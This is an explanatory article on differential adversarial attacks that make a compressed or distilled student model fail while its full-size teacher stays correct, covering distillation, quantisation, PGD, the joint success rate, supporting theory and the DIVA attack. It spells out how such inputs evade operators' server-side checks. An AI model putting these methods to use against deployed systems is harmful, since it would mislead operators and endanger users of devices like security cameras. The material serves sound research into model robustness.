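# Adversarial attacks that exploit the gap between a teacher model and its distilled or compressed student

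## Distillation, compression and adversarial examples

Model compression turns a large neural network, the *teacher*, into a smaller one, the *student*, that can run on the limited memory and power of a phone or camera. Engineers can train the student on the teacher's outputs, or they can prune or round the teacher's weights. Either way, the two networks give the same answer on almost every ordinary input. They are still different functions, and an attacker can search for inputs on which the student fails, often using the teacher's output probabilities for the same inputs.

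In the usual setting, a company trains and checks a model on its servers, then ships smaller copies. *A Tale of Two Models* (Hao, Awatramani and colleagues, 2022) cites Facebook's estimate that its models run on more than 2,000 different chips, in tens of thousands of types of phone and tablet. One large model may therefore need thousands of adapted versions, and operators typically validate and debug only the original. Suppose a security camera runs one of these versions, and someone alters an image so that the camera's copy misclassifies it but the original does not. An engineer who feeds the same image to the original will find nothing wrong.

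Large companies are still moving in this direction. In June 2026, Charlton (2026) reported in *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models* that Apple and Google had jointly developed foundation models, which Apple was adapting to run on both devices and servers. A month later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Apple eyes PrismML’s on-device AI for the iPhone* that Apple was in early talks with PrismML, a start-up whose compression shrinks a 27-billion-parameter model to under 4 GB.

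A compressed model can keep most of the original's accuracy and still behave differently from it. *Compressed models are NOT miniature versions of large models* (Rai, Pal and Awekar, 2024) compared the language model BERT-large with five compressed versions. All five differed significantly from it, and from each other, in their prediction errors and vulnerability to attack.

### Soft predictions and distillation

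The last layer of a classifier computes one raw score for each class, the *logit*. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $T$ is the *temperature*, normally 1. The vector of probabilities is the *soft prediction* or *soft label*, and the name of a single class is a *hard label*. A higher temperature shrinks the differences between the logits, which spreads the probability more evenly across the classes without changing their order.

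Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, take the example of a picture of a BMW. A good network gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, yet one many times larger than it gives "carrot". With invented logits of 6, 2 and 0 for the three classes, the soft predictions are:

| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 6 | 0.980 | 0.629 |
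| Garbage truck | 2 | 0.018 | 0.231 |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.002 | 0.140 |

At temperature 1 the exponentials are 403.4, 7.4 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 411.8, gives the probabilities. At temperature 4 the scaled logits are 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the exponentials are 4.48, 1.65 and 1.

The probabilities of the wrong classes show which mistakes are near misses, which a hard label does not. Hinton and colleagues tested how much this information helps a student network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Their large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained on hard labels made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large one's soft predictions at temperature 20, it made 74. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they adjusted a single bias term, the student still recognised 98.6% of the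 3s in the test set.

To match one soft prediction to another, an engineer needs a measure of how far apart they are. The usual choice is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the teacher's soft prediction $p$ and the student's $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the teacher's and student's output distributions is zero only when the two are equal. It is not symmetric, and when the teacher's distribution comes first, the classes to which the teacher assigns the most probability get the most weight.

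Distillation adds this measure to the ordinary training loss. In the form that Zhou and Shen (2026), in *Prune-Quantize-Distill*, use, the student minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(y, q) + (1-\alpha)\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(T)}\,\|\,q^{(T)}\big)$$

where $y$ is the correct label and the superscript marks soft predictions at temperature $T$. CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the correct class at temperature 1. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two terms. The factor $T^2$ is there because the gradients of the soft term shrink as $1/T^2$, and without it a change of temperature would upset the balance. Hinton and colleagues wrote the soft term as a cross-entropy too, which differs from the KL divergence only by a quantity that does not depend on the student. They found that the hard-label term should usually have considerably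 the lower weight.

Suppose a student computes logits of 6, 0 and 2 for the BMW, swapping the teacher's logits for the carrot and the garbage truck. Its hard label is correct and its confidence matches the teacher's, so an accuracy test shows no difference. The KL divergence is 0.031 at temperature 1 and 0.045 at temperature 4. The factor of 16 raises the latter to 0.73, so distillation at temperature 4 penalises the swap more than twenty times as heavily as at temperature 1. An attacker can use the same measure by holding both networks fixed and changing the input until the divergence is large. This is one form of *differential attack*, an attack whose objective compares the outputs of two models to find inputs on which they differ.

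### Pruning and quantisation

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero. Magnitude pruning removes a chosen share of the weights, those with the smallest absolute values, by multiplying them by zero: $W' = M \odot W$, where $M$ is a mask of ones and zeros and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Further training then recovers most of the lost accuracy. Unstructured pruning removes single weights anywhere in the network, which saves storage but not necessarily time. When Zhou and Shen removed half the weights of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, the file shrank from 42.65 to 26.97 MB, but the time per run rose slightly, from 2.45 to 2.55 milliseconds. Structured pruning removes whole channels or filters. Hardware benefits more readily from these larger, regular cuts, as Vemparala, Frickenstein and colleagues (2021) note in *BreakingBED*.

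Quantisation keeps the weights but stores them with fewer bits. *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (Jacob, Kligys and colleagues, 2017) describes a scheme in which an 8-bit integer $n$ stands for the real number $r = S(n - Z)$, where the scale $S$ sets the spacing and $Z$ is the integer that stands for zero. Eight bits allow 256 values. If the weights of a layer run from −1 to 1, neighbouring values lie about 0.008 apart, and rounding moves each weight by at most 0.004. The scheme rounds the activations, the numbers that pass between layers, in the same way. Binarisation goes furthest and leaves only −1 and +1; PrismML's 27 billion parameters in 4 GB come to little more than one bit each. Engineers can quantise a finished network without retraining it. Jacob and colleagues found that this works well enough for large networks but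 makes small ones much less accurate. One reason is that a single outlying weight stretches the range and makes the rounding of all the others coarser.

*Quantisation-aware training* reduces that loss by simulating the rounding during training. The network computes with rounded numbers on the forward pass, but the optimiser keeps the weights in floating point so that small updates can accumulate. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so its true gradient is useless. The *straight-through estimator* sets that slope to 1 instead, and an attacker who needs gradients through a quantised student can do the same. With 8-bit quantisation-aware training, Zhou and Shen's ResNet-18 shrank to 10.66 MB and ran in 0.99 milliseconds, while its accuracy fell only from 78.4% to 77.4%. A wider network on a harder dataset lost almost five points, so near-equal accuracy is common but not guaranteed.

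A pruned or quantised student keeps the teacher's architecture, and each of its weights starts from a specific teacher weight. In *Spear*, whose attack compares full soft predictions, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore write such a model as the dense (unpruned and unquantised) weights multiplied by a mask or by a quantisation function. Distillation into a new architecture has no such formula. It leaves the teacher's layers and parameters unchanged, as Mansourian, Ahmadi and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation*, and trains a separate network. The teacher and student may then share no weights, in which case only the student's training on the teacher's outputs connects them.

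In practice, engineers combine the methods. Zhou and Shen prune half the weights, apply quantisation-aware training and then distil the dense original into the compressed network, producing a 6.74 MB ResNet-18 with 79.6% accuracy. "Distilled" can therefore describe either a new network or a compressed copy of the teacher trained to recover accuracy, and an attack that works on one may not work on the other. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) also introduced *defensive distillation*, which uses the procedure to harden a network against attack.

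### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a set limit called the *perturbation budget*, ε, so that a model gets it wrong. For images, most of the experiments measure the change, δ, in the maximum norm, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, so no pixel value may change by more than ε. With values from 0 to 255 and a budget of 8, a pixel at 100 may end anywhere between 92 and 108, a change people generally cannot see.

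Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest way to find one, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

$L$ is the model's loss on input $x$ with correct label $y$, and $\theta$ denotes the weights. FGSM takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, rather than the weights as in training, and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were exactly linear in the input, no other change within the budget could raise it more. Many invisible changes can add up to a large effect because, in a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the output can shift by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels. On MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.25, FGSM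 gave a simple softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9%.

Real networks are not linear, and several small steps work better than one large one. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) repeats the update

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y)\big)\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ is now the step size and the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ brings any pixel that has strayed outside the budget back to its edge. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from up to 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone would do much better. This is the main reason why later authors use PGD as the standard of comparison, though it is a standard for attacks on one model: its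 loss contains no term for a second.

An attacker's access to a model determines what they can compute. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls an attack *white-box* when the attacker has full knowledge of the model, and *black-box* when the attacker has little or none and can at most send queries. *Grey-box* attacks fall between the two; the attacker may know the architecture but not the weights, for example. Black-box attackers may receive the model's confidence scores or only its final label, and the scores make it much easier to guide the search for an adversarial example. An attacker may also have different access to the teacher and the student. For example, someone who buys a phone can extract the student from it, while the teacher stays on the company's server.

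An attacker without access to a model can also compute the attack on a different model and hope that it carries over. This is a *transfer attack*, and a model the attacker trains for it is a *substitute model*. Adversarial examples often carry over, even between networks with different architectures and training data. The attacks covered here change only the input, unlike poisoning the distillation data, which corrupts the student during training.

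### Three goals and one measure

The teacher and the student give an attacked input $x'$ the hard labels $f_{\mathrm{tea}}(x')$ and $f_{\mathrm{stu}}(x')$. An attacker who only wants the device to fail needs $f_{\mathrm{stu}}(x') \ne y$, where $y$ is the true label. The attacker can ignore the teacher and run ordinary PGD on the student.

An attacker who expects the company to check suspicious inputs on its server needs an input $x'$ that the student gets wrong and the teacher gets right, so that $f_{\mathrm{stu}}(x') \ne y$ and $f_{\mathrm{tea}}(x') = y$. Differential attacks such as DIVA, which Hao and colleagues designed, aim to find such inputs.

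The attacker may instead target the teacher, seeking an input $x'$ for which $f_{\mathrm{tea}}(x') \ne y$. The attacker computes the attack on a student, either one that the company has released or a substitute distilled from the teacher's answers. The attack succeeds whether or not the student also fails.

The closer the student is to the teacher, the better an attack on one transfers to the other. This helps an attacker who wants to fool the teacher and hinders one who wants to leave its output unchanged. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2021) used FGSM and a second standard attack to generate adversarial examples for three compressed MNIST models. On average, only 18.6 out of 10,000 made the original and compressed models disagree. This was a preliminary check on an easy dataset, and the rate may be very different for larger images, but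 it shows that fooling a model can be quite a different task from making it disagree with its teacher.

The measure for attacks that must leave the teacher right is the *joint success rate*. Over $N$ test inputs that both models classify correctly before the attack, it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f_{\mathrm{stu}}(x'_i) \ne y_i \ \text{and}\ f_{\mathrm{tea}}(x'_i) = y_i\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Hao and colleagues use this criterion for what they call top-1 success, and they choose their test images so that all the relevant models are right at the outset. Without that filter, images on which the student was already wrong would count in the attacker's favour.

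Suppose two attacks are each tested on 1,000 images. The first fools the student on 980 of them and the teacher on 600 of those 980. The second fools the student on 950 and the teacher on only 20 of those. The first attack fools the student slightly more often and transfers to the teacher far more often. But its joint success rate, the share of images on which it fools the student and not the teacher, is 38%, against 93% for the second.

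## Why a student can fail where its teacher does not

Training matches a student to its teacher only on the inputs given to both. Ordinary images occupy a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and training does not force the student to follow the teacher outside that part. A change too small to see can be enough to move an image outside it.

### What the training data leave undetermined

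In a linear model, we can work out exactly what the student learns. The teacher multiplies an input $x$ by its weights $w_*$ to get a *margin*, $w_*^\top x$, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. The student does the same with its own weights $w$. In *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, Phuong and Lampert (2019) proved that if the student's weights start at zero and gradient descent fits them to the teacher's soft predictions, they converge to the projection of $w_*$ onto the span of the training inputs (the set of all weighted sums of those inputs). Each gradient step is itself such a sum, so training cannot move the weights outside that span. If the inputs span the whole space, the student recovers the teacher exactly.

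Students rarely start from zero. For any starting weights $w_0$, Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, give the end point as

$$\hat w = w_0 + P_X(w_* - w_0)$$

where $P_X$ projects onto the span of the training inputs. Whatever part of the initial difference lies outside that span is still there when training ends.

Suppose inputs have two features, $a$ and $b$, and $b$ is zero in every training example. The teacher's margin is $3a + b$, and the student starts with a weight of 1 on $a$ and 4 on $b$. Training raises the weight on $a$ to 3 but never changes the weight on $b$, so the student's final margin is $3a + 4b$. The two models agree whenever $b = 0$, so they give the same outputs on any test set drawn from the same data.

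The same formula gives a rough idea of how the type of compression matters. If the student starts as a rounded copy of the teacher, $w_0 = w_* + \Delta$, retraining removes the part of the rounding error $\Delta$ that lies along the data and keeps the rest. Quantised weights cannot move freely, so some error would remain along the data too. A student with new random weights starts much further from the teacher, so it should differ more from the teacher outside the data.

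In *Understanding Robustness in Teacher-Student Setting*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved a similar result for nonlinear networks with two layers of weights and ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. They treat the teacher as an *oracle* whose output counts as the correct answer for every input, so by definition it has no adversarial examples. The student is trained to minimise the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. They make the strong assumption that training has brought the gradient at the student's hidden layer close to zero at every point of a data region $R$ that contains infinitely many points.

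The proof extends a result from Tian's *Student Specialization in Deep Rectified Networks With Finite Width and Input Dimension* (2019). Tian gave the student more hidden units than the teacher and showed that, under mild conditions on the data, each teacher unit ends up with at least one student unit whose weights align with its own, which is called *specialisation*. Yang and colleagues studied the case where the data lie in a subspace $\mathcal{X}$ with fewer dimensions than the input.

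Their Theorem 1 covers the case in which the gradient is exactly zero. For each teacher unit $j$ that some student unit observes, there is a student unit $k$ with

$$\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal X}(w_k) = \lambda\,\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal X}(w_j^*), \qquad \lambda > 0$$

where $w_k$ and $w_j^*$ are the units' incoming weights. A student unit "observes" a teacher unit if it is active somewhere on the boundary at which the teacher unit switches on. Inside the data subspace, the two sets of weights therefore point the same way. Outside it there is no such condition. Adding any vector orthogonal to $\mathcal X$ to $w_k$, however long, leaves the student's output on the data unchanged.

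Theorem 2 allows a small gradient, of at most $\eta$, and data that are only nearly flat. For any subspace $\mathcal U$, some student unit satisfies

$$\sin\theta \le \frac{M_j(\mathcal U)\,K\,\eta}{\beta_{jk}}, \qquad M_j(\mathcal U) = O\!\left(\frac{1}{r}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the student unit's and the teacher unit's weights after projection onto $\mathcal U$. $K$ is the total number of hidden units in the two networks, and $\beta_{jk}$ is the inner product of the outgoing weights of the teacher unit and the student unit that observes it. The data's spread within $\mathcal U$ is measured by $r$, the radius of the largest ball that fits in the part of $R$ that lies in $\mathcal U$ and on the teacher unit's boundary.

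If $K\eta/\beta_{jk}$ is 0.01 and the hidden constant is 1, the weights agree to within about 0.6 degrees in a direction where the data spread widely ($r = 1$). Where the data are almost flat ($r = 0.01$), the bound is $\sin\theta \le 1$, which every angle satisfies. The bound therefore allows the weights to differ widely in that direction but does not prove that they do. Yang and colleagues report that the angle often stays large after many epochs of training, and they conjecture that this is where adversarial examples come from.

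A corollary shows that if a student unit matches no other unit inside the data subspace, its outgoing weights must be small, so it has little effect on the output for inputs in that subspace.

Two of the theorems' assumptions are far from ordinary compression. The student has more units than the teacher, and the teacher is always right, which is why Yang and colleagues explicitly distinguish their setting from distillation. The theorems therefore show that a gap can remain even when the student is large enough to copy the teacher perfectly, but they do not give the size of the gap for a given model compressed to run on a phone.

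### How well the theory fits real networks

A real teacher is also a trained network, with its own directions that the data never constrained. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, analysed such networks with standard random starting weights, training only the first layer. The part of each unit's weights that is orthogonal to the data keeps its random starting value throughout. If $\ell$ of the $d$ input dimensions lie outside the data subspace, and $k$ of the $m$ hidden units are active at an input, the gradient in the outside directions is at least

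$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

with probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$.

Images nearly meet the condition. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 3,072 numbers per image, but Melamed and colleagues found that 216 components account for 95% of the variance. If we treat the other 2,856 dimensions as empty and assume that half the units are active, the bound on the gradient is about 0.48. If the gradient stayed constant, a margin of 1 would then fall to zero over a distance of about 2, which is small compared with the length of an image with all values around 1, about 55. Melamed and colleagues also proved that a small perturbation in the dimensions the data doesn't use can flip the output, if those dimensions greatly outnumber the hidden units. The same perturbation works on many inputs. Smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights made the networks more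 robust.

If a teacher and student start from separate random weights, they should be sensitive to different directions outside the data, so an attacker may be able to fool one and not the other. They must still share some of these directions, because adversarial examples often transfer between networks. Yang and colleagues suggest this overlap arises because students tend to learn the same simple approximations of the teacher early in training, whatever their starting weights.

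Yang and colleagues tested their account on CIFAR-10 with four-layer convolutional networks, making the student about 10% wider than the teacher. They trained one set of students to match the teacher's logits and another to match only its predicted labels. After 300 epochs, robust accuracy, the share of attacked inputs on which the student still gives the teacher's label, was 62.8% for the logit-trained students and 25.8% for the label-trained ones. The logit-trained students' units also aligned more closely with the teacher's. Adding random noise to the training images, which spreads them into more dimensions, improved the alignment further.

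Another experiment in the same paper fits the theory less well. It ran PGD twice on each image from different starting points and called the result closer to the data subspace "in-plane" and the other "out-of-plane". The in-plane attacks lowered robust accuracy slightly more in all three groups of students, by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. The out-of-plane attacks should have done more damage if the students' vulnerability came mainly from directions outside the data. The test is weak, since both perturbations probably contain large components outside the subspace and all the students had already had adversarial training. Still, it leaves open how much of the vulnerability comes from those directions.

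A student can also fail because its capacity is limited. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trained 60 networks of each of four architectures to resist attack, using six training methods and ten random seeds. All 60 networks of the smallest architecture, MobileNet-V2, failed on the same 8,979 training images. All 60 of the largest, WRN-34-10, failed on the same 1,559. A large teacher can therefore robustly classify some images that a small student cannot learn to, however well the training data cover the space. Dang and colleagues find the same effect in the linear model. If the student's weights can move only within a smaller subspace, any part of the training inputs outside it does not affect what the student learns.

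A student does not match its teacher perfectly even when the two share an architecture. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) measured how often such students chose the same class as their teachers on test data, and agreement was always below 100%.

### Attacking the student or the difference

Yang and colleagues define two ways to search for an adversarial example within the budget around $x$. A *data-adversarial* example raises the student's loss against the fixed label $y$ of the original input:

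$$x' = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L\big[f(x'),\, y\big]$$

An *oracle-adversarial* example replaces the fixed label with the teacher's output on the changed input:

$$x' = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L\big[f(x'),\, f^*(x')\big]$$

Let $f$ be the student and $f^*$ the teacher. The data-adversarial search follows gradients through the student alone and treats the teacher's answer as constant within the perturbation budget. The oracle-adversarial search follows gradients through both networks.

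In the linear example, both models classify the input $a = 1/3$, $b = 0$ correctly, with a margin of 1. A sign-gradient attack on the student with a budget of 0.3 lowers both features by 0.3, to $a = 0.033$ and $b = -0.3$. The student's margin falls to −1.1 and the teacher's to −0.2, so both models fail. The result is a successful data-adversarial example, but the two models still agree about the class. Because the perturbation is small and the teacher is not an oracle, its negative margin means that the teacher is wrong too, not that the correct answer has changed.

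An attacker who wants only the student to fail can instead maximise the teacher's margin minus the student's:

$$(3a + b) - (3a + 4b) = -3b$$

The feature $a$ cancels out because both models use it in the same way, so the attack changes only $b$, lowering it to −0.3. The teacher's margin is now 0.7 and the student's is −0.2.

Maximising the difference is not always the better choice, however. The table gives the same two attacks with a smaller budget as well.

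| Budget | Objective | Teacher's margin | Student's margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Lower the student's margin | −0.2 | −1.1 | Both fail |
| 0.3 | Raise teacher minus student | 0.7 | −0.2 | Only the student fails |
| 0.2 | Lower the student's margin | 0.2 | −0.4 | Only the student fails |
| 0.2 | Raise teacher minus student | 0.8 | 0.2 | Neither fails |

With a budget of 0.2, changing $b$ alone cannot bring the student's margin below zero. The ordinary attack also lowers $a$, which brings both models close to an error, and the student makes an error first because it gives $b$ more weight. An attacker can choose between these behaviours by adjusting the weight on the student's margin in the objective, and DIVA's loss includes such a weight.

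### What soft predictions add

As with the swapped carrot and garbage truck, two models can differ even when their hard labels and confidence match. Suppose the correct class is the first of three, the teacher's soft prediction is $p = (0.70, 0.25, 0.05)$ and the student's is $q = (0.70, 0.05, 0.25)$. The KL divergence is

$$0.70\log\frac{0.70}{0.70} + 0.25\log\frac{0.25}{0.05} + 0.05\log\frac{0.05}{0.25} = 0.20\log 5 \approx 0.32$$

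in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. An attacker can start to increase this number long before either label changes.

To do so with PGD, the attacker needs the gradient of the divergence with respect to the input. Both $p$ and $q$ depend on $x$, so differentiating $\sum_i p_i(\log p_i - \log q_i)$ gives

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{KL} = \sum_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}\,\nabla_x p_i + \sum_i \nabla_x p_i - \sum_i \frac{p_i}{q_i}\,\nabla_x q_i$$

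The middle sum is zero, because the teacher's probabilities always add up to 1. That leaves

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{KL} = \underbrace{\sum_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}\,\nabla_x p_i}_{\text{through the teacher}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_i \frac{p_i}{q_i}\,\nabla_x q_i}_{\text{through the student}}$$

The student's term contains the teacher's probabilities but not their gradients, so an attacker who has the student's weights and can query the teacher for soft predictions can compute that term exactly. Computing the teacher's term requires the teacher's weights. Without them, the attacker has to estimate it using many extra queries.

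The effect is easier to see in terms of the logits. At temperature 1, with $z^{\mathrm{stu}}$ and $z^{\mathrm{tea}}$ for the two models' logits, the same gradient is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{KL} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,\nabla_x z_i^{\mathrm{stu}} + \sum_i p_i\Big(\log\frac{p_i}{q_i} - \mathrm{KL}\Big)\nabla_x z_i^{\mathrm{tea}}$$

For the three-class example, the factors in front of the logit gradients are:

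| Class | Teacher $p$ | Student $q$ | Factor on student's logit | Factor on teacher's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | −0.225 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.20 | +0.322 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.25 | +0.20 | −0.097 |

A positive factor means that the attack tries to raise that logit. In the student, it raises the logit for class 3 and lowers the one for class 2, which widens the existing difference. An ordinary attack on the student would have factors of −0.30, 0.05 and 0.25, so it would directly lower the logit for the correct class. The divergence attack does not do this to the student at first, because both models give that class the same probability.

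The attack raises the teacher's score for class 2 and lowers its score for the correct class, so following the full gradient can push the teacher towards an error. If the attacker drops the teacher's term, this push is removed, but the teacher's output still changes with the input. The robust training experiments described later measure the practical effect of including the term.

### Where the gradient vanishes

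If the two models agree exactly, $p_i = q_i$ for every class, so every logarithm in the teacher's term is zero. The student's term becomes $-\sum_i \nabla_x q_i$, which is zero because the student's probabilities also add up to 1. The divergence is at its minimum there, so gradient ascent has no direction to follow.

The linear example starts at one of these points. At $b = 0$ both margins are 1, and the squared difference between them, $9b^2$, has a slope of zero. The signed difference, $-3b$, has a slope of −3 there, which is why the attack in the previous table could start.

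The gradient is small but not zero when the student nearly agrees with the teacher. If the student's soft prediction in the three-class example were $(0.70, 0.23, 0.07)$, the gap in each of the last two classes would shrink to a tenth of its size, as would the factors on the student's logits, from 0.20 to 0.02. The divergence would fall from 0.32 to 0.004.

Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, met this problem while copying a model whose training data they did not have. They trained a generator, a network that produces images on which the student and the copied model disagree, and trained the student to remove the disagreement. As the student improved, the generator had less gradient to learn from. Their Hypothesis 1 is that, as the student converges to the teacher, the input gradient of the KL divergence becomes small compared with that of the $\ell_1$ loss,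 the sum of absolute differences between the logits:

$$\|\nabla_x L_{\mathrm{KL}}\| \ll \|\nabla_x L_{\ell_1}\|$$

Their argument writes $p_i = q_i(1 + \delta_i)$, where $\delta_i$ goes to zero as the models converge. The KL gradient is then no larger than about

$$\Big\|\sum_i \delta_i\big(\nabla_x z_i^{\mathrm{tea}} - \nabla_x z_i^{\mathrm{stu}}\big)\Big\|$$

The gradient of the $\ell_1$ loss has the same form, but with +1 or −1 in place of each $\delta_i$, so it lacks the shrinking factor. This does not prove that the gradient won't shrink, because the terms of the $\ell_1$ sum could cancel, or the two models' logit gradients could converge as well. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that a rigorous proof does not seem possible without further assumptions.

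Their measurements support the hypothesis. As the student's accuracy approached that of the model it was copying, the norm of the KL gradient fell sharply, while that of the $\ell_1$ gradient fell more slowly and by less. With the same number of queries, switching from KL to $\ell_1$ raised the student's final accuracy from 76.7% to 88.1% on CIFAR-10, and from 84.7% to 95.2% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The $\ell_1$ loss needs logits, but an attacker who receives only probabilities can approximate the logits by taking the logarithms of the probabilities and subtracting their mean. On three architectures the approximation was accurate to within about 0.00002, because the mean of the true logits was almost zero.

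A small gradient does less harm to PGD than to a generator. PGD uses only the sign of each component, so a gradient a thousand times smaller gives the same step, unless it is so small that numerical noise determines the sign or the computer rounds it to exactly zero, which stops PGD completely. Gradients can become this small when both models give the correct class a probability very close to 1.

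TRADES, a method of training robust networks, uses PGD to increase the KL divergence between a single network's outputs on the original and the changed image. Before the first step, the two images are identical, so the gradient is exactly zero. The usual remedy is to start from a slightly different input. *Torchattacks* (2020) records that the attack begins by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017) instead uses second derivatives to estimate the direction in which the divergence curves upwards most steeply. A teacher and student rarely agree exactly on an image, so an attack on the pair may not need either remedy, but a random start adds almost no computation.

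An attack that maximizes the divergence between teacher and student can still end at a point where both are right. In the linear example, with $a$ held at 1/3, a start slightly below $b = 0$ leads to $b = -0.3$, where only the student fails. A start slightly above leads to $b = 0.3$, where the margins are 1.3 and 2.2 and both models are right. If a logistic function turns the margins into probabilities, the divergence is 0.096 at the first point and 0.057 at the second. Both values are higher than any nearby, so an attack that reaches the second point will stay there. Using several random starts makes it more likely that at least one will reach the point where only the student fails.

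### Why divergence alone does not keep the teacher right

The KL divergence contains no reference to the correct label. It measures how far apart two predictions are, whichever of them is wrong. The following invented outcomes, in which class 1 is correct, show how little its size reveals about joint success:

| Teacher's prediction | Student's prediction | KL divergence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
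| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | 0.81 | Both right |
| (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) | (0.20, 0.05, 0.75) | 1.14 | Only the student fails |
| (0.20, 0.75, 0.05) | (0.70, 0.05, 0.25) | 1.70 | Only the teacher fails |
| (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) | 2.46 | Both fail, in different ways |

If an attack only maximises the divergence, either of the last two outcomes would score higher than the second, the only one that counts as a joint success.

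In *Faithful Knowledge Distillation*, Lamb, Brunel and colleagues (2023) found that a teacher and its distilled student both recognised an MNIST image as a 3 with high confidence, but responded differently to small perturbations of it. After one perturbation, the teacher still answered 3 while the student answered 8. After another, both answered 3 but with very different confidence.

They then measured how often an attack could make the two models' labels differ. On CIFAR-10 they distilled a student from a teacher trained to resist attack, and used 50 steps of PGD to push the student away from the teacher's label. The two models agreed both before and after the attack on 60% of test images with a budget of 4/255, and on 42% with a budget of 8/255. The remaining 58% at the larger budget includes images on which the models disagreed from the start, and disagreement requires only that the labels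 differ, so it is not a joint success rate. The teacher classified only 63% of unaltered images correctly.

An attacker who needs the teacher to stay correct must use the correct label in the search. The attacker can check the teacher's prediction as the attack proceeds and keep only inputs that the teacher still classifies correctly. Alternatively, the objective can reward the teacher's probability for the correct class, so that following the gradient tends to preserve the teacher's prediction while changing the student's.

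## The DIVA attack, which spares the original model

Hao and colleagues designed DIVA, short for "differential evasive attack", which changes an image to lower the student's probability for the correct label while keeping the teacher's high. The idea comes from differential testing, in which software engineers run two implementations of the same function on one input and look for cases where the outputs differ. The teacher is a full-precision image classifier, and the student is a version that a company has quantised or pruned for its devices.

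### What the attack maximises

For an image with correct class $y$, let $p_y$ be the teacher's probability for that class and $q_y$ the student's. The loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{DIVA}}(x') = p_y(x') - c\,q_y(x')$$

and the attacker maximises it with PGD, following gradients through both networks at every step.

This loss uses only one entry of each soft prediction. In the earlier three-class example, both models gave the correct class a probability of 0.70 but favoured different wrong classes. With $c = 1$, the loss is zero, as it would be for identical predictions, although the KL divergence is 0.32.

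A larger weight $c$ puts more emphasis on fooling the student and less on keeping the teacher right. The table gives scores for the four invented outcomes that the KL divergence ranked badly, using three values of $c$.

| Outcome | $p_y$ | $q_y$ | $c = 1$ | $c = 2$ | $c = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.18 | −1.02 |
| Only the student fails | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
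| Only the teacher fails | 0.20 | 0.70 | −0.50 | −1.20 | −3.30 |
| Both fail | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.20 |

At every weight, the case where only the teacher fails now ranks last. But the highest score still doesn't always go to a joint success. At $c = 1$ it goes to an image that both models classify correctly, because the teacher is so confident about it, and at $c = 5$ it goes to an image that fools both. Only $c = 2$ ranks the joint success first, and a different weight might be best with other predictions.

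The choice of weight matters less than the table suggests. Hao and colleagues tried six weights from 0 to 10 on three quantised networks. The best weight was 10 for ResNet50 (96.9% joint success rate), 1 for MobileNet (94.4%) and 0.1 for DenseNet121 (97.7%). They made 1 the default because it gave the highest average.

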